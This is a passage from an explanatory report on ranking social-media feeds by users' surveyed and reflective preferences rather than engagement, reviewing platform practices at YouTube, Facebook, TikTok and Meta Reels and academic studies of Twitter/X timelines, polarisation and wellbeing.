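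Weighting also assumes that light users who reply are like light users who don't. If satisfied light users are twice as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, 54% of light users are satisfied rather than 70%, and the overall figure is 47% rather than 55%. The platform could not discover this from the replies. Statisticians call the missing answers "missing not at random", because whether a person answers depends on what the answer would have been.

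Weighting cannot correct for a group in which nobody replies, or for a question about the wrong thing. It also cannot identify people who tap any button to dismiss the survey, a problem that Yu and colleagues acknowledge and leave for later work.

### Predicting the missing answers

A few thousand answers a day are too few to train a large ranker from scratch, but platforms can build on the models they already use to predict clicks, likes and shares. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company does this for Reels, its short-video feed. Meta asks randomly chosen users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It converts each answer to a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict the result. The model's main inputs are the existing ranker's predictions, supplemented by some information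 about the user and the video. Such a model might learn, for example, that people tend to give poor ratings to videos they are likely to click but unlikely to share.

Meta compared the new model with the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests. When the old rules classed a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The share of real matches identified rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and the share of all videos classed correctly rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. The new model still misses about a third of the videos that match a user's interests, and more than a third of the videos it picks out don't match.

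One platform at the workshop said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers. The predictions therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in the answers (0.2 squared). Part of the rest is noise that no model could predict. Several platforms also found that a single model worked better for some subjects, such as cats, than for others, such as politics, and that they might need to collect extra answers where it did badly.

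Surveys are most useful when they reveal something that behaviour doesn't, but those answers are also hard to predict from behaviour. Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers to their survey had little statistical connection with likes, shares and other engagement, which they take as evidence that the survey adds new information. But they then rely partly on engagement to predict how everyone else would answer, and those predictions can recover only some of that information.

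Predicted survey answers, like predicted clicks and likes, need to be calibrated, meaning right on average. YouTube checks its predictions against survey answers it kept out of the training data.

Yu and colleagues report calibration before and after they corrected for who replies to surveys. The correction reduced the TikTok model's overestimate of complaints about sexual content from 15% to 2%. It helped little with the share of people who said they disliked a video, where a 6% overestimate became a 5% underestimate. In the quarter of cases where a reply was least likely, the corrected model predicted only about 54% of the complaints about sexual content that people made, up from 26%. All of these checks rely on people who replied, because a platform has no answers to compare its predictions with for people who never do.

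### How much an endorsement should count

TikTok's formula multiplies each predicted survey answer by a weight and adds the result to the scores for likes, follows and other behaviour. The earlier mixture of clicks and endorsements for the outrage clip (A), the friend's news (B) and the explainer (C) has the same form, with the weight here called k:

score = click probability + k × share endorsing on reflection

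| k | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order | Clicks per 1,000 views of the top post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.24 | A-B-C | 300 |
| 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.415 | B-C-A | 150 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | C-B-A | 100 |

A platform can use the survey to estimate how many people would endorse each post, but the survey can't show how many clicks an endorsement is worth. A platform that sets k to 0.45 is treating one endorsement as worth 0.45 clicks. More survey answers would improve the estimates, but choosing k would still be a value judgement.

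The effect of k also depends on how accurately the model predicts endorsement. The table assumes that the platform knows the true endorsement shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. A weak but well-calibrated model keeps its predictions close to the average, which is 0.5 for these three posts. If it detects only a fifth of the real differences, it predicts 0.44, 0.52 and 0.54. With k at 1, the scores are then 0.74, 0.67 and 0.64, and the outrage clip ranks first again. The platform would have to raise k above 2.5 to put the explainer first. So survey answers may have almost no influence on the ranking even when a platform publishes a large weight for them. A better measure of their influence is how often the order changes when the survey term is removed.

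Bakhshi and colleagues use a more cautious formula. A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, and a penalty if it is below 0.38. Anything in between keeps its old score. They set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the videos above it would get a positive answer. Leaving the middle scores unchanged limits the damage from uncertain predictions, but it also means a weak model leaves most of the old ranking in place. The platform still has to choose the size of the boost, because the survey answers don't determine it.

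### YouTube and Facebook

In its 2021 blog post *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube explains that it added watch time to its ranking in 2012 because people were clicking on videos that turned out not to be what they wanted. Views immediately fell by 20%. But people could also regret videos they had watched for a long time, so YouTube began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave the video four or five stars. It also trained a model to predict ratings for viewers it hadn't asked.

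The four-star cut-off matters because people rate generously. Workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. If most videos pass, valued watch time becomes almost the same as watch time. Cunningham and colleagues think this is why the answer choices in one YouTube survey were mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

YouTube also overrules its surveys in some cases. It says in its post that some people may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that it doesn't want to recommend them. For news and information, assessments based on trained evaluators' judgments can outweigh satisfaction.

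In 2019, Facebook began using answers to the question "Is this post worth your time?" Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019), in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, say that it used them first to rank links and then, from August, to rank photos and videos too. To predict whether someone would find a link worthwhile, Facebook looked at the type of post, who it came from and how much engagement it had received. From July 2020 it also used surveys to push down posts that people were unlikely to want to see.

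In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Facebook product director Gupta (2021) announced tests of further questions, such as whether people found a post inspirational, and said that engagement would remain one of many signals. By the time of the workshop, five of the seven platforms represented there were using surveys about individual posts in this way.

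None of these announcements gives the weight of the survey term.

### Choosing the weight by its effect on engagement

A platform that doesn't want to decide what an endorsement is worth could A/B test several values of k and keep the one that gets the most clicks, but the surveys may then have no effect on what users see. In the three-post example, if users see only the top post, any k too small to move the outrage clip out of first place gets the most clicks.

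Most large platforms try to increase retention, meaning how often people come back, and not just clicks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where a platform can have an objective: the company's overall goals, a team's goals for the next 6 to 12 months, the measure that decides whether a change launches, and the ranking formula itself. A platform can put survey answers in the formula but launch only the changes that increase daily users. The surveys then affect the feed only as far as they help retention.

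Platforms can use retention in several ways to decide what goes into the formula. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) defines satisfaction in a short-video app as a weighted sum of viewing time, likes, shares and other behaviour. It sets the weights based on how each behaviour relates to the time people later spend in the app. In practice, this satisfaction score is a forecast of engagement.

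Bakhshi and colleagues used retention to choose the survey question. They collected about 200,000 answers in 18 countries to three questions: whether a video was worth the user's time, whether it matched her interests, and how likely she was to return to the platform for more posts like it. They then tested which answers helped predict whether she would come back the next day. A model without survey answers was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the "worth your time" answers did not change this, and the answers about interests raised it only to 78.2%, but the answers about returning raised it to 83.0%.

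The researchers therefore built their ranker on the question about returning. That makes sense for predicting visits, but a user can expect to return for more outrage clips and wish she wouldn't. The "worth your time" question is closer to what she would endorse on reflection, but the researchers passed it over because it didn't predict whether she would come back.

In a 14-day test, the new ranker increased sessions per user by 0.03% and reduced reported content by 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish long-run value to users.

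A platform can sometimes improve both survey ratings and engagement. Meta tested its Reels model on more than 10 million users and reports that high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. It also says that every launched use of the model improved its main measures of retention. When the workshop met, several platforms had said that survey models could help retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. The two Meta accounts now provide some, though it comes from the company itself. Published results also favor successes, because a company probably wouldn't launch a change that improved ratings but reduced retention, and would have little reason to write about it.

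Short tests make this selection worse. Launch experiments usually last one or two weeks, but the effects of better content can take months to appear. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality measures from the feeds of a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. A platform that relied on two-week results would have made the wrong decision in both cases, even if it cared only about retention.

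Platforms have good reason to monitor retention, since a feed can't help people who don't open it. A platform could set a limit in advance, such as a 1% drop in visits, and choose the k that gives the best survey results within it. The limit would still be a value judgement, but the platform would have stated how much engagement it was prepared to lose. An outsider can find out what a platform is really maximising by asking what it did the last time survey ratings rose and visits fell.

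### Signs that the survey score is failing

Small platforms in particular struggle to collect enough answers. At Kuaishou's rates, a platform with a million daily video views would collect fewer than 100 answers a day. That is enough to estimate average satisfaction to within about ten percentage points, but not to compare dozens of topics or languages.

Even on a large platform, behavioural data can outweigh the survey answers during training. To prevent this at Kuaishou, Li and colleagues give the survey its own small set of parameters, which the behavioural data can't change. Another training step then nudges the main ranker towards ordering videos as the answers imply. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time also rose by about half a per cent in both. Li and colleagues interpret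 this as lasting value to users, but a week of longer viewing could equally come from more tempting videos.

They also argue that their survey is valid because satisfied users behaved more positively towards the same videos. Some agreement is reassuring, but if the answers always matched behaviour, there would be no reason to survey people. The more useful cases to study are therefore those in which people watched to the end and said they were dissatisfied.

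Predictions also become less accurate as people, subjects and posts change, a problem known as drift. A model trained before an election may misjudge political posts during it. Li and colleagues update their survey model continuously because a fixed one soon goes out of date. After launch, every platform needs to keep surveying users about a random sample of the posts they view and compare the new answers with the predictions. It needs to make this comparison separately for each kind of content, because an overestimate for politics and an underestimate for sport can cancel out in the average.

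The new ranker can also make its own predictions less accurate. If it moves up posts with high predicted ratings, it will include some whose ratings it has overestimated. A model that was well calibrated on the old feed can therefore overestimate ratings for the posts at the top of the new one.

Creators will have a reason to exploit those errors. They can ask followers to like a post, and groups of users already report posts strategically to push them down. Surveys are harder to manipulate because the platform decides who sees them, but creators may be able to influence the predictions instead. The Reels model uses predicted engagement as an input, so a trick for getting likes might also raise the predicted survey score. A warning sign would be a creator's predicted ratings rising while the ratings people actually give stay the same. Neither Meta nor TikTok reports testing for this.

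A platform can also manipulate its own survey. Cunningham and colleagues note that staff can try different wordings until they find a harmless-sounding question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

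## Comparing feeds ranked by clicks and by reflection

Platforms tend to publish the tests of survey-based ranking that went well. Outside researchers have less reason to be selective, but they can't change a platform's ranker, so they either build small recommenders or rearrange posts the platform has already picked.

### What readers gain and give up

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes two recommenders for news articles. One predicted what a person "actually" wanted to read, and the other predicted what they would "ideally" want to read. To train them, the researchers asked 898 people to rate 52 articles on both questions and to say how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later. The models learned to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from the "read now"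 and "save for later" answers about the other 42.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave those answers for the 42 articles. Each was then randomly assigned a recommendation from the other ten, which was either their predicted "actual" favourite, their predicted "ideal" favourite or an article picked blindly. Both personalised recommendations did better than the blind one on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. For them, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

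| Measure | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The ratings are on a 7-point scale. The payments are hypothetical, and almost half the participants in a pilot study said they would pay nothing.

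People who turned down the recommended article were supposed to get a random one from the same ten. So 60% of the ideal group preferred a random draw to the article the model had picked for them. The researchers had everyone read the recommended article anyway, so that the later ratings wouldn't come only from people who liked the look of it. The benefit was about as large for people who had turned the article down as for people who had chosen it. On a real feed, though, those who turned it down would have scrolled past and gained nothing.

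The wording of the question about feeling better off also seems to favor finance tips, and participants answered it within minutes of reading. The gap in time well spent is probably the fairer measure of the benefit, at about 0.4 points compared with 0.7 for feeling better off.

Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed so much, which made the sacrifice from ranking by reflection look small. In the training data, the ideal model's picks scored 14.8 points higher out of 100 than the actual model's on how much people would ideally read them, and only 4.4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to. A platform with millions of posts and years of click records could find something far more tempting than a story about a paternity scandal, so it might lose many more clicks by switching to reflection. The study also measured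 "actual" preferences by having people report them on a slider, rather than by observing what they read.

In the training data, personalisation raised people's actual ratings by 6.6 points over giving everyone the most popular article, but it raised their ideal ratings by only 3.2. This may be because people's ideals are more alike than their temptations. If so, a platform with few survey answers could get much of the benefit by using a post's average endorsement, which takes far fewer answers to estimate than each user's endorsement. But perhaps the model of ideal ratings was just worse at predicting how people differ.

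Ranking people's own Twitter timelines by what they said they wanted didn't reduce their enjoyment. In an audit by Milli and colleagues in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts from their engagement-ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked users whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" each one. A yes counted as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1.

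The engagement timeline averaged 0.53 and the chronological one 0.51, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. By users' own account, Twitter's algorithm did barely better than chronological order, although the company's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when they had the algorithm.

The researchers then simulated a third timeline from the ten posts each user most wanted. Those posts made people happier than the engagement timeline did (1.25 compared with 1.03 on a scale from 0 to 4).

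The two studies probably disagree about enjoyment because they asked different questions. Asking what people "ideally want to read" encourages them to think about self-improvement, while people asked what they "want to be shown" can easily include jokes. The simulated timeline also used each person's real answer about every post, which no platform has. A ranker whose predictions correlate with those answers at around 0.2 would produce a much smaller gain.

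### Whether people keep using the feed

Khambatta and colleagues found that people who had read the ideal article were slightly more likely to say they would use the service again (3.48 compared with 3.30), although people may stop opening a feed they enjoy less. The finding fits the dual-self model of feeds, in which the reflective self decides whether to open the app. However, an intention to return is also a stated preference, and people may overestimate how much they will want finance tips later, just as they do when they fill a reading list.

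The researchers predicted that people who received the tempting article would be more willing to read similar articles in future. This was the only one of their 11 predictions that failed. Among people who turned down their article but read it anyway, the ideal group was 0.27 points more willing to read similar ones. If that result holds up, people might come to like a feed they would not have chosen at first. But the researchers hadn't predicted it, and there was only borderline evidence that people who turned down their article differed in this way from those who chose it.

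In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a feed over several days instead of a single article. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. A user writes down what she wants to see more of, such as scientific fun facts, and what she wants to avoid, such as video games. As she scrolls, the extension suggests further preferences and asks whether borderline videos fit the ones she has. For example, if she watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it offers to help her avoid them.

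Compass also tries to get YouTube's algorithm to recommend more of what the user asked for. When fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match a request, the extension searches for matching videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. If the recommendations change too slowly, it inserts matching videos into the feed directly.

The researchers recruited 15 participants for the trial through personal connections and word of mouth. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a version without the prompts, in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or restart the adjustment. Everyone could complete up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

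Videos matching what people had asked for made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% without the prompts. They accounted for 58.7% of watch time with Compass and 21.0% without, so most of the difference in watch time comes from what the feed contained. But judging by these averages, people with Compass also watched each matching video nearly one and a half times as long as other videos, while people without the prompts watched both for about the same time. At least in this small group, people did watch the videos they had asked for.

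The share of matching videos was expected to rise, because the extension is designed to raise it. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds, but with so few people, their higher ratings for time well spent could easily be due to chance. The group without prompts still had a settings page, so the trial mainly shows what the prompts add to that page, rather than how Compass compares with ordinary YouTube. The prompts seem to add a lot. People with Compass revised their preferences 11.5 times each on average, while the other seven, one of whom forgot that the system existed, made one revision in total.

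It's less clear that the prompts brought out what participants wanted on reflection. Participants mostly asked for topics, such as Beatles history or the Champions League, and rarely mentioned the pace of the feed or compulsive use. Barua and colleagues think that prompts in the feed draw attention to whatever is on the screen. Someone who answers between two videos is also still in a scrolling frame of mind.

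The researchers set the length of the sessions, so the trial can't show whether people would have watched for longer or stopped sooner. Ten days would also be too short to tell. The most relevant evidence over longer periods is still the YouTube and Facebook tests of content quality, in which the early effects on use later reversed.

Those companies were testing their own ideas of quality, which may differ from what users would endorse. The tests show that a fall in clicks, like the drop from 52% to 40%, poorly predicts how much people will use a product a year later, but not that a feed ranked by reflection would recover in the same way.

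A longer trial would also need to count the people who leave. If a feed ranked by reflection drives away everyone who finds it dull, a survey of the remaining users would show higher average satisfaction and make the feed look successful.

### Political posts

When posts are about politics, engagement ranking does slightly worse than chronological order at showing users what they say they want. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, political posts in the engagement timeline scored 0.47 on whether people wanted to see posts like them, compared with 0.52 for those in the chronological timeline, a gap of 0.18 standard deviations. Far more people still said yes than no to the political posts in the engagement timeline.

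The political posts that Twitter picked were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all posts, the engagement timeline was more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. It left people feeling angrier but also slightly happier. The researchers had expected it to make people less angry, reasoning that platforms test whether their rankers keep users coming back. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and about 77% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

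In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values of 715 American X users with their "For You" feeds. They collected the feeds in September and October 2024 and had a language model score each post for 19 values that also appear in the value-ranking experiment, such as caring and tradition. Then they estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from an account the user followed would appear in the user's feed.

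The researchers compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the order in which X boosted them. A correlation of 1 would mean that X gave the biggest boost to the values the person held most strongly, and −1 would mean the reverse. The average was −0.15. The values in posts from accounts people chose to follow matched their own better, with a correlation of 0.30. X therefore started with posts that broadly suited its users and tended to boost the ones that suited them less.

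The mismatch was larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlations were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Participants hadn't noticed the mismatch. Both groups thought that X boosted values a little like their own, so a platform that waited for complaints might never hear about the problem.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. The posts people liked or reposted usually fitted their values. Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't (−0.07), and Republicans to posts that fitted slightly (0.06). X gave replies a lot of weight, so when a Democrat argued with a post she disliked, the ranker may have shown her more like it.

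The data on replies are very thin, though. The researchers could analyse 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies were 6.8% of engagement, which suggests about 65 replies in all. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

A simpler possible explanation is that the ranker favours popular posts. The posts that got the most engagement across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so favouring them could produce the party gap whatever individual Democrats reply to. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has evidence for both explanations. X boosted right-leaning posts by a similar amount for left-leaning users (22%) and right-leaning ones (25%), as we would expect if the ranker favoured popular posts. But it boosted toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning users and had no clear effect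 for right-leaning users, which fits better with people being drawn into arguments.

X may since have reduced the problem. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that giving extra weight to replies to friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier helped to run the product, and his claim is not a published measurement, but it supports the researchers' explanation. It also means that a feed from 2024 may be a poor guide to the current one.

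Someone's answer about a post is stronger evidence of what she wants to see than a mismatch with her values, because the values people hold in life only loosely match the ones they want in their feeds.

### Fewer posts from the other side

Ranking by what people say they want makes a feed calmer than ranking by engagement does, but may also make it more one-sided. The table compares the two timelines that Milli and colleagues collected with two they simulated from users' answers.

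| Average across posts | Chronological | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users want to see posts like these (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Anger expressed (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Hostile to political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |

The posts in the stated-preference timeline (third column) were still slightly angrier than those in the chronological one. But half of the available posts came from the engagement timeline, and a random selection from both timelines would have scored about 0.45, so people's choices leaned towards the calmer posts.

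Most of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the user's political opponents. Hostility fell for a similar reason, as people rejected posts that attacked their own side and kept posts that attacked the other. Posts hostile to the user's opponents made up 34% of political posts in the engagement timeline and 33% in the stated-preference timeline. The stated-preference timeline also had a larger share of posts from the user's own side than either of the original two. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the engagement timeline in how people felt about their opponents after reading.

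Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race. People's considered ratings favoured their own group less than their reactions did. Favouring one's own political side may be less of a reflex. Many people would defend it on reflection, so a ranker that follows their reflective preferences will favour their side too.

The researchers reduced the hostility with almost no effect on how well the timeline matched users' stated preferences. In the last column of the table, a hostile post loses half a point. A hostile post that the user wants to see still scores 0.5, above any post she is indifferent to, so the penalty only changes the order of posts that would otherwise tie. This halved the share of political posts that were hostile to the user's opponents, to 17%, and the timeline no longer tilted towards her own side.

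Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts worked so well because users had only three possible answers, which left many posts tied. A platform that predicts endorsement to several decimal places would have hardly any ties. It would have to decide how far to depart from what users want in order to reduce hostility, which is the same kind of judgement as deciding how much weight to give a survey.

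The narrowing may also be partly due to the small pool of posts. Each user had only about 20 to choose from, and few of those may have been civil posts from the other side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome such posts if a platform could find them.

Epstein told 404 Media that feeds matched to people's values could become echo chambers, which he called "a very scary and dark reality". He also guessed that many people care about seeing a range of views, but said he had no data on this. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, he gives the same warning about a browser extension his team has built, which re-ranks feeds by users' values. Feeds in the Compass trial were about as varied with the prompts as without them, but the researchers measured variety of content in general, not of political views.

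Braghieri and colleagues' Facebook experiment is some evidence for Epstein's guess, since participants added news outlets from the other side once it was easy. The young adults who arranged feeds for an invented person also talked a lot about balance.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Twitter ones, because the questions were about different things. Someone can want a third of her political news to come from conservatives and still reject each conservative post Twitter shows her when asked about them one at a time. If a platform asks only about single posts, it will give her a one-sided feed that she never asked for. It could instead ask what mix of political views she wants, and use her answers about single posts to choose the best posts from each side.

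## Measuring wellbeing and ranking for it

A user could get exactly the mix of posts she asked for and be no happier. To rank for wellbeing, a platform has to find out how her life is going. That is harder to measure than her opinion of the feed, and it depends on many things besides the feed.

### What the scales measure

Wellbeing questionnaires differ in how much of a person's life they cover. In momentary mood surveys, people report how they feel right now, and researchers may prompt them by phone several times a day. On the WHO-5, a short index from the World Health Organization, people rate how much of the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm or rested. For life satisfaction, they rate their life as a whole, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Symptom scales, which come from medicine, include the GAD-7, which covers seven signs of anxiety, and the PHQ-8, which covers eight signs of depression.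 A score above a cut-off suggests that someone may need help.

These measures can give conflicting results even when everyone answers honestly. One bad evening can lower a person's mood, while her life satisfaction depends heavily on things such as work, money and marriage. Doctors use symptom scales to identify people who are unwell, so the score of someone with no symptoms can't improve, even if a better feed cheers her up. Good and bad feelings can also rise together. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, the engagement timeline left people angrier but also slightly happier.

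A platform that ranked by mood or anxiety symptoms might stop showing war news to the person who has decided to keep following it. A platform that ranked by life satisfaction might keep showing it, since her satisfaction may stay the same, or even rise if she thinks a decent citizen keeps informed. Ranking by mood can also promote things people don't endorse, such as gossip that cheers someone up but that she considers a waste of time. Measuring wellbeing can't settle whether a platform may overrule people to improve their mood, because that is a moral question.

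Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, registered an experiment to measure stated preferences, behaviour and wellbeing in the same people. They planned to ask at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26 how much they would pay to keep certain kinds of video, such as weight-loss content, out of a feed. Participants would then watch a stream of TikTok videos for up to ten minutes, skipping any they wanted to, and answer questions about their mood and body image. If women who had offered money to avoid weight-loss videos watched them anyway and felt worse, ranking by clicks would conflict with both their stated preferences and their wellbeing. The researchers have not posted results.

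### Paying people to leave

The best evidence that platforms affect wellbeing comes from experiments that pay people to stay off them. In an influential 2020 study, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and two colleagues paid some participants to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Deactivation improved their wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations (SD), according to a summary in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026).

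*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test, run before the 2020 presidential election with nearly twenty times as many people. The sample included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Some of the authors worked at Meta, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and text.

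The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Because the control group also deactivated their accounts, both groups had similar reasons to give answers they thought the researchers might want. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the previous four weeks.

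| Effect of deactivating | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Reduction in daily time on the app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Share of that time spent on other phone apps | About three-quarters | About all of it |

The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 61 outcomes they tested. Both effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 SD would move the median user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to just above the 52nd. By comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average.

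Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and people willing to leave for $25 a week may differ from those who weren't. The experiment also took place around an election, which might have made social media unusually stressful. But Allcott and colleagues found no clear sign that leaving helped politically engaged people more, as we would expect if political posts were the main source of that stress.

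### From leaving a platform to ranking its posts

A deactivation experiment, in which people leave a platform, removes every post at once, so its result can't show which posts to rank higher or lower. Suppose that on one platform, friends' news raises wellbeing by 0.04 SD and outrage clips lower it by 0.10 SD (these numbers are invented). Leaving would improve wellbeing by 0.06 SD, but removing only the clips would improve it by 0.10 SD. Suppose leaving also improves wellbeing by 0.06 SD on another platform, where the posts are harmless but people lose sleep because they scroll late at night. Reordering the posts there would help only if it got people to bed earlier.

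The effect also depends on what people do instead. Participants who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, so the study compares Instagram with those apps rather than with time offline. Each participant also left while most of her friends stayed. The students in the TikTok trap wanted everyone to leave together, and that could affect their wellbeing quite differently from leaving alone.

### Experiments that changed the feed

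In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Their 9,386 American participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts in each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the platform's usual ranking or to one of five alternatives.

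The main aim was to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, but the researchers also measured wellbeing with the WHO-5. A separate index covered people's recent experiences on the platforms, such as whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean worse wellbeing, worse experiences or less hostility, and asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5% level.

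| Change to the feed | Wellbeing | Experiences | Party hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts moved up | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.015 |
| Constructive posts moved up, toxic posts moved down | 0.003 | −0.016 | −0.042* |
| Political posts replaced with ones that challenge stereotypes | 0.013 | −0.064* | −0.020 |
| Political posts replaced with ones both parties might value | −0.013 | −0.010 | −0.011 |
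| News added from credible, varied outlets | −0.016 | −0.068* | −0.044* |
| All five combined | −0.003 | −0.038* | −0.027* |

None of the five rankings detectably changed wellbeing. But the 95% confidence interval for the combined effect runs from −0.040 to 0.034 SD, so the study could have missed a benefit more than half as large as that of leaving Facebook. The extension also worked only on computers, where participants averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms. Just over half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total. Most of their scrolling was probably on phones, so even a ranking that mattered a great deal might have had no visible effect on wellbeing.

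People's experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenge stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news may have upset people, or that the added posts may have displaced ones they valued. In Braghieri and colleagues' Facebook experiment, people who chose new outlets themselves later reported more satisfaction with their news. Choosing the outlets may explain the difference, although the questions differed between the two studies.

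The five rankings together increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day and reduced it on Facebook by 0.37 minutes. Judged by engagement, the change would have been a success on X and a failure on Facebook, but neither result measures wellbeing.

Hiding abuse, probably the first step anyone designing a feed for wellbeing would take, worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD in a six-week experiment with 664 people. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used an extension that hid toxic posts and comments on the same three platforms. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on one of the scales rose by 12 percentage points. Another group, for whom the extension hid a similar share of posts at random, showed no such effect, so removing posts doesn't by itself explain the result.

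People whose feeds had toxic posts removed also felt lonelier, by 0.34 SD. The increase in loneliness was larger for those whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary people rather than large accounts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think users also learn what people around them are arguing about from hostile posts in their social circle, and feel left out without them.

This effect is more than twice that of leaving Facebook altogether, which is surprisingly large for a filter that worked only on computers. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a similar toxicity classifier to move toxic posts down in the feeds of 1,400 people, whose wellbeing hardly changed (0.003 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06). However, moving a post down is milder than hiding it, and the WHO-5 might miss a change that a symptom scale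 detects. Until someone repeats the filtering experiment with more people, its result is a reason to test toxicity filters for side effects, but only weak evidence that seeing abuse improves anyone's wellbeing.

A third experiment measured enjoyment of the platform rather than wellbeing. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* summarises a 2026 *Nature* study by William Brady and colleagues, who built three feeds for 2,000 Bluesky users. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third favoured constructive discussion and demoted toxic posts and posts from people who post constantly. Over the eight weeks around the 2024 election, the engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the vote, and nearly 80% more after it.

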